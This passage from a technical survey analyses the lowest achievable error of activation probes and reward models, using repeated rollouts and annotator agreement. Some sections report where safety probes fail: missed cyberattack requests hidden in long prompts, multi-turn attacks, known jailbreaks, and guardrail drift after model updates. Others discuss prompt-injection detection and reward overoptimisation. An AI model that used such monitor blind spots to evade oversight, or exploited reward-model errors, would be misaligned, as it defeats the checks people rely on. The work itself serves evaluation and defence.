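| Right answers, NQ-open, Qwen3-14B | 1 | Brier | 0.166 against 0.177 (better) |
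| Trust in a model's judgements | 1 | Brier | 0.196 against 0.184 (worse) |

Several of these papers conclude that the information is mostly linear, but estimation error could again be hiding a network's advantage. Some scores also leave almost no room for improvement. For example, on one dataset in the reduced-precision study, the best probes already had an AUROC of at least 0.997.

The ConceptKT result is the clearest evidence of a gain. The richer probe did better in all twelve comparisons, though they share the same questions and so are not independent. The paper describes the gain as small relative to the distance from chance and calls the information largely linear. This is consistent with a gain, because a linear probe may capture most of what a network can use and still have measurable room for improvement.

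The improvement on NQ-open may not require a nonlinear probe. Calibration error fell from 0.079 to 0.039, while AUROC rose only from 0.826 to 0.835. The linear probe's settings came from another dataset, TriviaQA, so recalibrating its scores on NQ-open might remove much of the difference in calibration error.

Comparing probes by accuracy alone can hide a large drop in another metric. *MedProb* (2026) probed models that answer questions about medical images. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network raised average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B from 81.4% to 81.6%, but lowered macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight, from 82.3% to 71.3%. The two probes evidently made different mistakes.

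A large gap can also arise because the linear baseline was not trained as a probe. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) compared a trained network with the language model's own output layer, applied to activations from earlier layers. For geography questions on Gemma-2-2B, the network reached 100% accuracy and the output layer 28%. Billa attributes such gaps to nonlinear encoding. But the output layer is a fixed linear map, and a linear probe trained on those activations might close much of the gap.

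### Access to more tokens or layers

Attention-based probes have produced much larger gains, but they usually change the input as well as the function. An attention probe gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average over all the tokens. A linear probe on one token has a different input, so its L\* may be higher.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained both kinds of probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions while the model was still reasoning. The attention probe was right 87.98% of the time and the linear probe 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, about as well as guessing, so memorisation does not explain the high score. The paper attributes the gap to the linear probe using only one token at a time, because the model does not keep information about its answer at every token. Both probes also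 used the same learning rate and number of epochs, which may have suited one better. A linear probe on the average of all tokens would help show how much of the gap comes from using more tokens and how much from a more flexible function.

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, none very long. The test data included attacks hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The overall error in the table is a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

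| Probe | Overall test error | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% |
| Attention over all tokens | 3.53% | 87.9% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window counts | 2.64% | 3.0% |
| Attention over all tokens, with long prompts in training | 2.38% | 1.3% |

The differences are too large to come from lucky starting points. The selected starting point typically had a test error only 0.3 percentage points lower than the median one.

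All four probes read every token at one layer, but the linear probe uses only the average activation, which a short harmful request among a million tokens hardly changes. The attention probes have access to more input if we define the input as that average, but they are richer functions of the same input if we define it as all the activations. The attention probes also pass each token through a small network before the attention step, so the table does not show how much that network contributes.

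The last row shows that more suitable training data helped the ordinary attention probe even more than the new design did. Much of the ordinary probe's error on long prompts therefore came from differences between the training and test data, not from a limit of its probe family. The gains in the table are weak evidence about approximation error on data like the training set. On the public datasets, where training and test data were alike, the attention probe beat logistic regression by only 0.03 AUROC.

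A researcher can separate the two kinds of change by training a linear probe and a network on the smaller input, and the same pair on the larger one. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used a design of this kind to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Going from one layer to three adjacent layers lowered the linear probe's mean AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956 and raised that of a network with skip connections from 0.897 to 0.909. The linear probe's decline does not mean that the extra layers were useless, because a linear probe on three layers could ignore two of them. Fitting more weights, or differences between training and test data, could have caused the decline. All the probes trained for ten epochs at one learning rate, so the networks' low scores may also be due more to these settings than to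 the type of probe.

Even at a single layer, a probe can read different inputs. Most probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) instead used probes that read the outputs of individual parts before they joined the total. This improved a version of AUROC by 7–12%, depending on the model and how tokens were combined, without changing the function family.

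### Agreement among several kinds of predictor

If three very different predictors all give the same poor result, a researcher may suspect that the target is unpredictable. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. To change a fact stored in a language model, an editing method calculates a change to the output of one layer. The paper tests whether the change needed in English predicts the change needed for the same fact in another language. The table gives the R² of ridge regression, a two-layer network and a nearest-neighbour method on Llama-3.1-8B.

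| Language | Ridge | Network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Hindi | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Urdu | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Chinese | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

The agreement is informative because the three methods have different weaknesses. Ridge regression misses curved relationships, nearest neighbours miss patterns that spread over many dimensions, and a network can pick up some of both. A strong linear pattern, or a smooth one in a few dimensions, would probably have raised at least one of the scores. A correction built with similar tools and a similar amount of data would probably gain little from the English change alone.

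It is much weaker evidence about L\*. Verma and colleagues estimate the share of variance that no function of the English change can explain as one minus the best R², which is at least 96%. They prove that this unexplained variance limits every possible correction of that kind. But the theorem applies to the true share, and fitted predictors can only give an upper bound on it. The true share could even be zero. If every fact has a distinct English change, and the editing method always calculates the same change for the same fact, then a lookup table could map each English change exactly to the other change. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited set of predictors.

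The three methods also share their training data and inputs, so they can all fail for the same reason, such as too few examples for thousands of dimensions. The method based on products of labels, described in the previous section, could test for a linear signal that is too spread out for ridge regression to use. No such test covers every nonlinear signal. For example, all three methods would fail to learn parity of many bits or a pseudorandom function from any realistic amount of data.

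*PoolBench* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from agreement of this kind. On three language models, both linear probes and networks recognised easy concepts almost perfectly and stayed near chance on hard ones, many of them syntactic. The paper says this rules out a more expressive model detecting the hard concepts. But the text determines its own syntax, so if the activations identify the text, nearly all the error of both probes is excess error.

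Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, added a vector to a model's activations to make it perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. In 10 combinations of task and model, this worked even though the model's output layer almost never found the right answer when applied to the unmodified activations of intermediate layers. A two-layer network found the answer in 5 of the 10. In the other 5, every decoder Nadaf tried failed, yet once the vector was added, the model's remaining layers produced right answers from those activations, with help from the activations at other tokens.

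Nadaf also ran a control task, in which the same network has to learn arbitrary labels, and counted a result as a success only if the network did clearly better on the real task. This ruled out six apparent successes at naming the colours of objects. In these, the right colour was among the network's top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but only because a few colours are common.

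## The lowest achievable error for models of human preferences

A reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Let X be the prompt and both responses, and let Y be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. Annotators differ, so the conditional mean m(X) is the share of annotators in the population who would pick the first response. A second annotator's vote on the same comparison is a second draw of Y.

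### What an agreement rate determines

As for any two independent draws of a 0/1 target, L\* is half the rate at which two annotators disagree. If annotators vote independently and agree at a rate A, then

$$L^* = \frac{1-A}{2}.$$

The agreement rate only partly determines the best possible accuracy in predicting one annotator's vote. The best guess is always the more popular response, which is right with probability ½ + d, where d is the distance between m and one half. Since m(1 − m) = ¼ − d², the average of d² is (A − ½)/2. No d is larger than one half, so d is at least 2d², and its average is at least A − ½. The average of d is also at most the square root of the average of d². Therefore

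$$A \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{A-1/2}{2}} .$$

| Agreement rate | Lowest Brier score | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.200 | 60% to 72% |
| 73% | 0.135 | 73% to 84% |
| 85% | 0.075 | 85% to 92% |
| 95% | 0.025 | 95% to 97% |

Both ends of each range can occur. With 73% agreement, if annotators are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no predictor can exceed 73% accuracy. If instead 84% of annotators favour the same response in each comparison, a predictor that always picks the more popular response is right 84% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest value that the ceiling on accuracy can have, though people often treat it as the ceiling itself. An annotator who predicts a colleague's vote from their own opinion is right with probability A, and a model can do better by learning which response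 is more popular.

More votes per comparison narrow the range, but no fixed number reduces it to a single value. K votes on each of a very large number of comparisons determine the average of any polynomial in m up to degree K, and nothing more. L\* is the average of a quadratic, so two votes per comparison are enough to determine it. The distance from m to one half has a kink at one half, so no polynomial matches it exactly.

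With two votes per pair of responses, the range for the best achievable accuracy is up to 12.5 percentage points wide. A third vote doesn't narrow the range if the order of the two responses is random, because the rate A at which two votes agree already determines the share of unanimous triples, which is (3A − 1)/2. Four or five votes reduce the maximum width to 6.8 points, and fifty reduce it to about 0.6.

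### Averaging votes into soft labels

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses soft labels (a recorded probability for each item) to estimate the Bayes error, which is one minus the best possible accuracy. If each soft label c equals the true probability, the average of min(c, 1 − c) is an unbiased estimate. With 10,000 items, it is within 0.007 of the Bayes error with 95% confidence. *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso) extends the method from two classes to several by averaging one minus each item's largest class probability.

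In practice, soft labels are often averages of a few votes, which makes the estimate of the Bayes error too low. For example, three annotators can never split evenly. If the population is evenly split, the minority share among three votes averages 0.25, but the true value is 0.5.

With two or three votes, the expected minority share is exactly m(1 − m), so the method estimates L\* instead of the Bayes error. At 73% agreement, it would put the accuracy ceiling at 86.5%, although the ceiling can be at most 84%. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the bias, because it affects each comparison in the same way.

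*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proves that averaging K votes never overstates the Bayes error on average. The shortfall for one item is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{K\,|2m-1|} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2K}} .$$

The shortfall therefore shrinks like 1/K where opinion is lopsided but may shrink only like 1/√K where opinion is nearly even. The paper applies this to CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for each test image in CIFAR-10. Separating animals from other objects is so easy that a good classifier has an error of 0.05%, so the shortfall is at most 0.003. The bound in Ishida and colleagues' paper would have allowed a shortfall of up to 0.56. Preference data are less favourable because many comparisons are close. If the population is evenly split, 50 votes give an average minority share of 0.44 instead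 of 0.5.

Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if the researcher knows which answer is more popular for each item. The researcher then counts the votes against that answer, and one vote per item is enough. Jeong and colleagues infer the more popular answer by averaging all labels for the same input, which works when each input has many labels.

When each input has only a few votes, a researcher can use some of them to choose an answer and another to score it. The resulting error rate is that of a real predictor, so on average it is at least the Bayes error. The share of votes in the minority is on average at most the Bayes error, so the two estimates bracket it, apart from sampling noise. When each input has only one label, Jeong and colleagues average over nearby inputs, which brings back the bias from distant neighbours.

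### Why calibrated soft labels can mislead

Soft labels can also come from the stated confidence of an expert or a language model. Such labels are often checked for calibration, but *Practical estimation* gives an example in which calibrated labels are useless. Suppose two equally common classes are perfectly distinguishable, and every item has a soft label of 0.5. The labels are perfectly calibrated because half of the items are positive, but they give an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. As with a recalibrated probe score, the estimate applies only to predictors whose sole input is the soft label.

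The isotonic correction described earlier can repair distorted probabilities only if they put the items in the right order. For preferences, the soft label has to rise whenever the share of annotators who favour the first response rises. A language-model judge that overrates long responses would violate this condition. Random noise in the soft labels also adds an error that more comparisons do not reduce. This error is proportional to the noise's standard deviation, which can be as high as 0.22 for averages of five votes.

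Ishida and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable error for predicting whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, would accept a paper, given the reviewers' average score. They used the final decisions to convert each average score into a probability of acceptance. The estimated lowest error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. Two papers with the same average score can have different chances of acceptance, so a predictor that also read the reviews might have a lower error than these estimates.

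The soft labels must also come from the same labelling process as the test labels. Ishida and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two classes in four different ways and used annotators' votes from CIFAR-10H to estimate the minimum error for each. An image classifier had a lower error than the estimated minimum in all four cases. The creators of CIFAR-10 had found images by searching for each class name, shrunk them, and asked people to remove mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators had to identify the shrunken images without knowing the search term, so their votes were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against votes from CIFAR-10H instead, its error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum.

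### A ceiling for graphic design preferences

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to compare graphic designs by four image-generation models. The panels used nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. The four images for each prompt make six pairs, so the dataset has 4,320 pairs with five votes each. The votes split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

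Zhu and colleagues report two upper limits on accuracy in predicting the majority vote. One is the average share of votes in the majority, 74.1%. The other, 76.7%, is the accuracy a model would have if it were always right on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and right half the time on 3–2 pairs. The best model they trained reached 61.1%, and nine existing models scored between 49.9% and 54.3%.

Neither ceiling is an upper bound. If all five designers flipped coins, both formulas would give 68.75%, because chance alone produces majorities, but no predictor could be right more than 50% of the time. The formulas can also be too low. If 70% of designers preferred the same image in every pair, the votes would split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on 17%, 39% and 44% of pairs, which is close to the actual figures. The second formula would then give 78%, but a predictor that always named the favoured image would match the majority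 84% of the time. It would be right on 70% of the 3–2 pairs, for which the formula uses 50%.

If the votes are independent draws from a population of designers, the three vote shares give a range for the best possible accuracy. Two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, so L\* is 0.212. With five votes, the data also determine the average fourth power of m − ½. These figures put the best possible accuracy between 63% and 69% for predicting a single vote, and between 70% and 81% for predicting the majority of five.

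The values are lowest if designers split evenly on 53% of pairs and 79–21 on the rest, and highest if they split 67–33 on 96% of pairs and are unanimous on the others. Both reported ceilings fall inside the range for majorities, so the true ceiling could be above or below them. A sound predictor could exceed 78% accuracy, although Zhu and colleagues call any accuracy above that suspect. Their trained model is at least nine points below the ceiling in either case, apart from sampling noise.

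This calculation assumes a new panel for each pair, but the same five designers voted on every pair in their half of the data. If each designer would always vote the same way on the same pair, the majority vote depends only on the images, and a model that learned these five people's tastes could in principle reach 100%. Testing the designers' consistency would require them to vote on some pairs twice, and Zhu and colleagues report no repeated votes.

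### A lower bound on error for emotion labels

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable error for predicting which of seven emotion categories a randomly chosen annotator would give a text. It uses GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. Vote shares gave an estimate of 0.258, and a Bayesian estimator designed for small samples gave 0.391. A widely used classifier had an error of 0.388, so about a third of its error appears removable under the first estimate and none under the second.

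Inoshita split each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the minimum and the other to score the classifier, so that noise in the same votes would not affect both figures. Inoshita also fitted a model in which each annotator sometimes gives a random label, and removed this noise from the vote shares. The estimated minimum was then 0.150, or 39% of the classifier's error. This percentage fell as low as 34% in other settings, and Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

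This claim is sound if annotators vote independently, because vote shares understate the lowest error on average. It could also be stronger for a classifier scored on the recorded labels, because those include the annotators' random slips, which no classifier can predict. Without removing the slips, the same calculation gives about 52%. Removing them makes sense only if the target is what careful annotators would say.

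The 52% is compatible with any true share from 52% to 100%, so the other 48% may not be removable. Most texts had three annotators, so the group used to estimate the minimum usually had two. With two votes, the vote-share estimate is on average between half the true minimum and all of it.

### Adding the annotator to the input

A reward model may receive information about the person whose vote it predicts, such as their identity, profession or earlier choices. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any added input lowers L\* by the average squared distance between the old and new conditional means. This is another form of the earlier decomposition for text and activations. For example, suppose voters fall into two equally large groups, and on every comparison 90% of one group and 10% of the other pick the first response. If the model doesn't receive the voter's group,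 m is always 0.5 and L\* is 0.25. Adding the group as an input lowers L\* to 0.09 and raises the best possible accuracy from 50% to 90%.

To estimate the lower figure, a researcher has to draw both votes from the same group. Two members of one group agree 82% of the time, so the estimate is (1 − 0.82)/2 = 0.09. If the input includes the annotator's identity, both votes must come from the same person, far enough apart in time that the person does not remember the first. The higher figure of 0.25 still applies to a reward model used for people whose group is not in its input.

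Zhu and colleagues argue that their designers do not form factions with different tastes, because cycles, in which a majority prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A, occurred in only 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would produce cycles in 21%. But a low rate of cycles does not rule out factions. Two factions with opposite rankings would produce none, because the larger faction would win every vote. Agreement between individual designers is better evidence. In one panel, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria, so giving the model the voter's identity as an input would probably lower L\*.

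Wang and colleagues use the identity to study a second readout of a language model's activations. Their reward model consists of five linear probes that predict scores for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. The probes read a frozen Qwen3 model's activations both at the marker that ends the response and as an average over the response's tokens. The identity implies that adding the average lowers L\* exactly when it changes the conditional mean of the score for some share of inputs, so a change in only the spread of the scores does not lower L\*.

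In their linear model, the score is AE + BM plus noise, where E is the state at the end marker and M is the average. The gain is then the mean squared size of

$$B\,(M-\mathbb{E}[M\mid E]).$$

The average can help only by adding information that the end state lacks. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the end state almost surely identifies the whole text, so the average is a function of the end state and the gain in L\* is zero.

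Adding the average can still improve a linear probe, which might not be able to calculate it from the end state. Wang and colleagues also prove that the best linear probe on both readouts is at least as good as the best one on either alone, since it can give the other zero weight. In their tests, probes on both readouts ranked responses correctly 66.0% of the time with the 4-billion-parameter model and 68.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 65.3% and 67.7% for the end state alone. These small gains are in ranking accuracy rather than squared error.

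### When annotators share errors

Repeated votes measure how much annotators disagree, not how often they are wrong. If all annotators overrate long responses, they agree more and L\* falls. The lower L\* is correct for predicting their votes, but the best predictor of those votes also overrates long responses. L\* therefore does not bound the error in predicting which response is actually better. Wang and colleagues' probes, for example, learn from the average scores of two language models, so a probe that matched those scores perfectly would reproduce any mistakes the two models share.

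Annotators may also share an influence that is missing from the reward model's input, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose all annotators see the same response on the left, some of them tend to pick whatever is on the left, and the reward model's input doesn't include the order. Their votes are then correlated even when the input is fixed, and a correlation of ρ lowers the estimate from L\* to (1 − ρ)L\*, as with correlated rollouts.

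For example, if L\* is 0.20 and ρ is 0.25, agreement rises from 60% to 70% and the estimate is 0.15, which is still a valid lower bound on L\*. But the accuracy range is no longer valid. The true ceiling is between 60% and 72%, while 70% agreement suggests one between 70% and 82%. A reward model with 68% accuracy might then seem to have room for improvement when it has none. Randomising the order separately for each annotator and preventing them from conferring removes these two sources of correlation.

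### The best scalar reward

The best predictor considered so far can assign each pair of responses its own probability. Most reward models instead give each response a single score r and predict that y beats y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the sigmoid. This limits which preferences they can represent, even with unlimited data.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. To fit these preferences exactly, a reward model would need score differences equal to their log-odds, which are log 2 each. No set of scores can do this, because the three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, while score differences around a loop always add up to zero.

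By symmetry, the best scalar reward under log loss gives all three responses the same score.

| Predictor for the three-response cycle | Brier score | Log loss | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pairwise predictor | 0.222 | 0.637 | 67% |
| Best scalar reward | 0.250 | 0.693 | 56% |

The accuracy figure for the scalar reward comes from ranking the responses in an order that gets two of the three majorities right. Estimating L\* from repeated votes would give 0.222, and a researcher who compared a scalar reward's error with that figure would find an excess of 0.028 that training cannot remove.

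The cycle above can arise even if every annotator has consistent preferences. Suppose there are three equally large groups of annotators, with the rankings y₁ > y₂ > y₃, y₂ > y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₁ > y₂. Their combined votes produce exactly this cycle. Within each group, a scalar reward can predict the choices as accurately as desired, so adding the group to the input reduces the lowest achievable error to zero.

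A scalar reward can fail to fit combined preferences even when they contain no cycle, though the added error may be tiny. Suppose half of all annotators choose according to scores of 4, 2 and 0 for y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the other half choose at random. Then y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.69, y₂ beats y₃ with the same probability, and y₁ beats y₃ with probability 0.74. A scalar reward that matched the first two probabilities would predict 0.83 for the third. The scalar reward with the lowest log loss is off by about 0.04 on all three, which adds only 0.0014 to the Brier score.

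Dong and colleagues split a reward's excess log loss into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the reward model's internal features are the same for responses that annotators treat differently. Agreement cost is the mismatch between the reward's predictions and the preferences that those features still capture. They argue that richer features reduce embedding loss but increase agreement cost, because they reveal more conflicts between preferences. In experiments on jokes, types of sushi and chatbot responses, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

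But the best scalar reward cannot get worse when features are added, because it can ignore them, as in the proof about zero weights. In the three-response cycle, the total is 0.057 with either set of features. It is all embedding loss when the features cannot distinguish y₁ from y₃, and all agreement cost when they distinguish all three responses. If the larger feature set contains the smaller one, a rise in the total must come from how the rewards were fitted or from restrictions on them.

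Dong and colleagues also use cycles to derive a lower bound on agreement cost. For three randomly drawn responses, let C be the sum of the log-odds around the cycle, and let κ be the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. If a reward's predictions are no more extreme than the combined preferences, its agreement cost is at least 1/18 of the average of κC². When the responses in the example are drawn with replacement, the bound is 0.012 and the actual agreement cost is 0.038.

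The bound requires the true preference probabilities. With only a few votes per pair, noise adds cycles and makes the estimate of C² too large. Random rankings, for example, produce cycles in 21% of prompts.

Cycles can also be too rare to matter much. In *TASTE*, only about 12% of prompts had a cycle, and with four images per prompt, reversing one of the six pairs always removes it. Some set of separate scores would therefore match the observed majority on 98% of pairs. The model that scored each image separately matched it on 58.3%, and one that read both images together matched it on 61.1%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to a structural limit of separate scores, but nearly all of the first model's shortfall must have other causes, such as noise in the votes, too little training data or features that lack the relevant information.

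## Reading the bounds together

A lower bound from repeated draws and the errors of trained probes are most informative when they come from the same cases.

### An invented case with two rollouts per prefix

Suppose a team samples 2,000 partial solutions (prefixes), each from a different problem, and has the model finish each one twice under its usual settings. The team has already trained a linear probe and a small network on last-token activations from other problems, and it scores both against the new rollouts. Both rollouts succeed on 500 prefixes, both fail on 900, and they disagree on 600. So 40% of rollouts succeed, and the disagreement rate is 30%.

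Half the disagreement rate gives an L\* of 0.150, with a standard error of ½√(0.3 × 0.7/2,000), or 0.005. The linear probe has a Brier score of 0.190 and the network 0.178. The rest follows by subtraction. For the intervals, we assume a standard deviation of 0.20 for each probe's two-draw products and a root-mean-square difference of 0.11 between the two probes' predictions.

| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
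|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable Brier score, L\* | 0.150 | 0.140 to 0.160 |
| Linear probe's excess error | 0.040 | 0.031 to 0.049 |
| Network's excess error | 0.028 | 0.019 to 0.037 |
| Network's improvement on the linear probe | 0.012 | 0.009 to 0.015 |
| Highest possible R² | 0.375 | 0.33 to 0.42 |

The linear probe has an excess error of 0.040, and the network removes 0.012 of it. No function of these activations can remove more than about another 0.028, or another 0.037 at the upper end of the interval.

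The variance of the outcome is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so the linear probe has an R² of 0.21 and the network has an R² of 0.26. The network's R² is low partly because the ceiling is 0.375. Only 0.09 of the 0.24 variance is predictable from the text, and the network captures 0.062 of that, or 69%.

These statements hold however the chance of success varies between prefixes, but they require a random sample of prefixes, independent rollouts from the same settings, and probes that the team fixed before scoring them. The intervals also use a normal approximation. An exact binomial bound on the disagreement rate shows with 95% confidence that L\* is at least 0.141. For the network's excess error, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit of 0.062, because a single product can range from −0.25 to 1.

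The figures do not show how much of the remaining 0.028 a trainable probe on these activations could remove, or whether improving on the linear probe would take more labels or a richer family of probes.

### The same case with one rollout per prefix

Suppose the team had run only the first rollout for each prefix and measured the same Brier scores. The table does not account for sampling noise.

| Statement | Two rollouts per prefix | One rollout per prefix |
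|---|---|---|
| Network's improvement on the linear probe | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| L\* | 0.150 | Between 0 and 0.178 |
| Highest possible R² | 0.375 | Between 0.26 and 1 |
| Linear probe's excess error | 0.040 | Between 0.012 and 0.190 |
| Most that any probe could gain on the network | 0.028 | 0.178 |

The two probes can still be compared, with a standard error of about 0.0021 instead of 0.0016. But the data no longer support any limit on further improvement, because the labels could have come from a lookup table with an L\* of zero. Running one rollout on each of 4,000 different prefixes would take as much compute as the original design and would not establish such a limit. A nearest-neighbour estimate would not establish one either without a smoothness assumption.

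### Four possible results

In the next table, L\* stays at 0.150 while the probes' errors vary. The invented case falls between the second and third rows, because the network closes 30% of the gap.

| Result | Linear probe | Best richer probe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.155 | 0.154 | No probe on this input can do much better on average squared error |
| Large gap that richer probes close | 0.190 | 0.154 | The fitted linear probe was missing usable information |
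| Large gap that they do not close | 0.190 | 0.187 | The text allows better predictions, but nobody has found a probe that makes them |
| Error below the minimum | 0.135 | Not needed | The measurement is wrong |

A small gap should first be compared with the predictable variance. If only 1% of rollouts succeed, a probe that ignores its input and always predicts 1% has an error of 0.0099, so its gap is below 0.01. In the first row, the gap of 0.005 is small because it is only 6% of the predictable variance of 0.09. The gap can also look too small if the rollouts used to estimate L\* are noisier than the labels used to score the probe.

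Overlap between training and test data is another cause, and exact matching may not catch every copy. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, the researchers separated their data by exact text, but 8 pairs of prompts across the splits still matched when they ignored capitalization and spacing. If a small gap passes these checks, more labels and richer probes are unlikely to help much. A lower error would require a different input, such as later text, or a different target.

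When a richer probe closes a large gap, the linear probe might have been able to close it too. The team can find out by retuning the linear probe's penalty and training it on more labels. This check matters if the team wants a probe that uses little compute, or wants to claim that the model stores the information nonlinearly.

A large gap that remains with richer probes has the most possible explanations. The easiest to check is a fault in the rollouts, such as a shared random seed or cached answers. The next is the position at which the probe reads. Subhnil and colleagues found that for about half of their traces, the activations stored for the final step came from a token in an earlier step. Rollouts that start from the end of a step depend on text after that token, so part of the probe's gap is unavoidable given its input. If the rollouts and the position are both correct, the team can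 plant a signal of the missing size and test whether its training procedure finds it. It can also fine-tune a language model to predict success from the text itself. If that model reaches 0.155, the information is learnable, and the obstacle is the activations or the probe. If it fails too, the target may be too hard to compute.

With a Brier score of 0.135, the average two-draw product would be −0.015, more than three standard errors below zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for an error below the minimum. Overlapping problems cannot explain it either, provided the rollouts are fresh. A probe that has memorised a prefix may output its exact success rate, but it still cannot predict the outcome of a new rollout better than that rate allows. Either the probe had access to the scoring outcomes, perhaps because it trained on them or reads text from after the prefix, or the two figures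 refer to different targets. The team can test this by freezing the probe, drawing two new rollouts per prefix and computing both figures from those.

### Rare cases and low false-alarm rates

The excess error is an average, so it can be small even when the error on a small group of inputs is large. If the average is ε, a group that makes up a share p of cases can have an excess error as high as ε/p. The network's 0.028 is compatible with an excess error of 0.56 on 5% of prefixes, where its predictions would typically be off by 0.75. A researcher can check a group by averaging the two-draw products within it. Rare groups need their own sample for this, because 5% of 2,000 prefixes is only 100, which gives a standard error of 0.02.

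This check works only for groups defined by the input. Subhnil and colleagues sorted incorrect traces by what had gone wrong, which depends on outcomes. Their probe for the 8-billion-parameter model was well calibrated overall, yet it gave a probability of success of at least one half to 81% of the incorrect traces that a single step had ruined, and to 47% of those that stayed recoverable throughout. Some misses are unavoidable, because even a perfect probe gives a high probability to some attempts that then fail. But a second probe on the same hidden states, trained on rollout success rates, reversed the order of the two groups. It ranked a ruined trace above a recoverable one 40% of the time, compared with 76% for the first probe. The activations evidently contained information about the difference that the first probe did not use, though the two probes also differed in design.

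Safety filters have a related problem, because they have to catch harmful prompts while flagging very few harmless ones. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful and the text fully determines which ones are, so L\* is zero. A probe gives 0.30 to every harmful prompt, 0.31 to 2% of the harmless ones and 0 to the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.0068, below the 0.0099 of a constant guess, and its AUROC is 0.98. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful prompt also flags 2% of the harmless ones, so the probe can't catch any harmful prompts under a false-alarm limit of 1%.

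Real probes show a milder version of this. In *Operating-Point Failure*, a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.917 caught only 39.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm target. On another dataset, a probe for the same model had an AUROC of 0.970 and caught 71.3%. The detection rate at the intended threshold has to be measured directly, with enough harmless prompts to estimate a rate of 1%.

### New data

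Both L\* and the excess error are averages over the population that supplied the test cases. If the mix of inputs changes but the conditional mean stays the same, and no kind of input becomes more than w times as common, the excess error can grow by a factor of at most w. With w = 10, the network's 0.028 could become 0.28, which is worse than always guessing one half. There is no limit on the excess error for inputs that never occurred in the test population.

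The averaged linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini shows how large such changes can be. At the same threshold, it missed 13.7% of short attack requests, 63.3% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, 70.5% of attacks that used known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety measures), and almost all attacks in very long prompts. Researchers could not have predicted these higher miss rates even from a proof that the probe was optimal on short requests.

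The language model under the probe can change too. In 18 comparisons, *Operating-Point Failure* replaced the model with a later version but kept the probe and threshold fixed. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, which updated Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, because an update that shifts all scores together preserves their order. Rescoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold required no new labels, and it brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

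When a probe predicts the model's own success, updating the model also changes the target. The old L\* no longer applies, and the team needs new rollouts as well as new activations.

### Optimising against a reward model

Optimisation changes the reward model's inputs by design. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model, then called the policy, to write responses that score well. Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates.

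Suppose that 999 in 1,000 responses to a prompt have a true reward of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining response has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 1. The reward model's excess error is only 0.001.

| Responses sampled, N | Chance of picking a worthless response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4995 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.495 |
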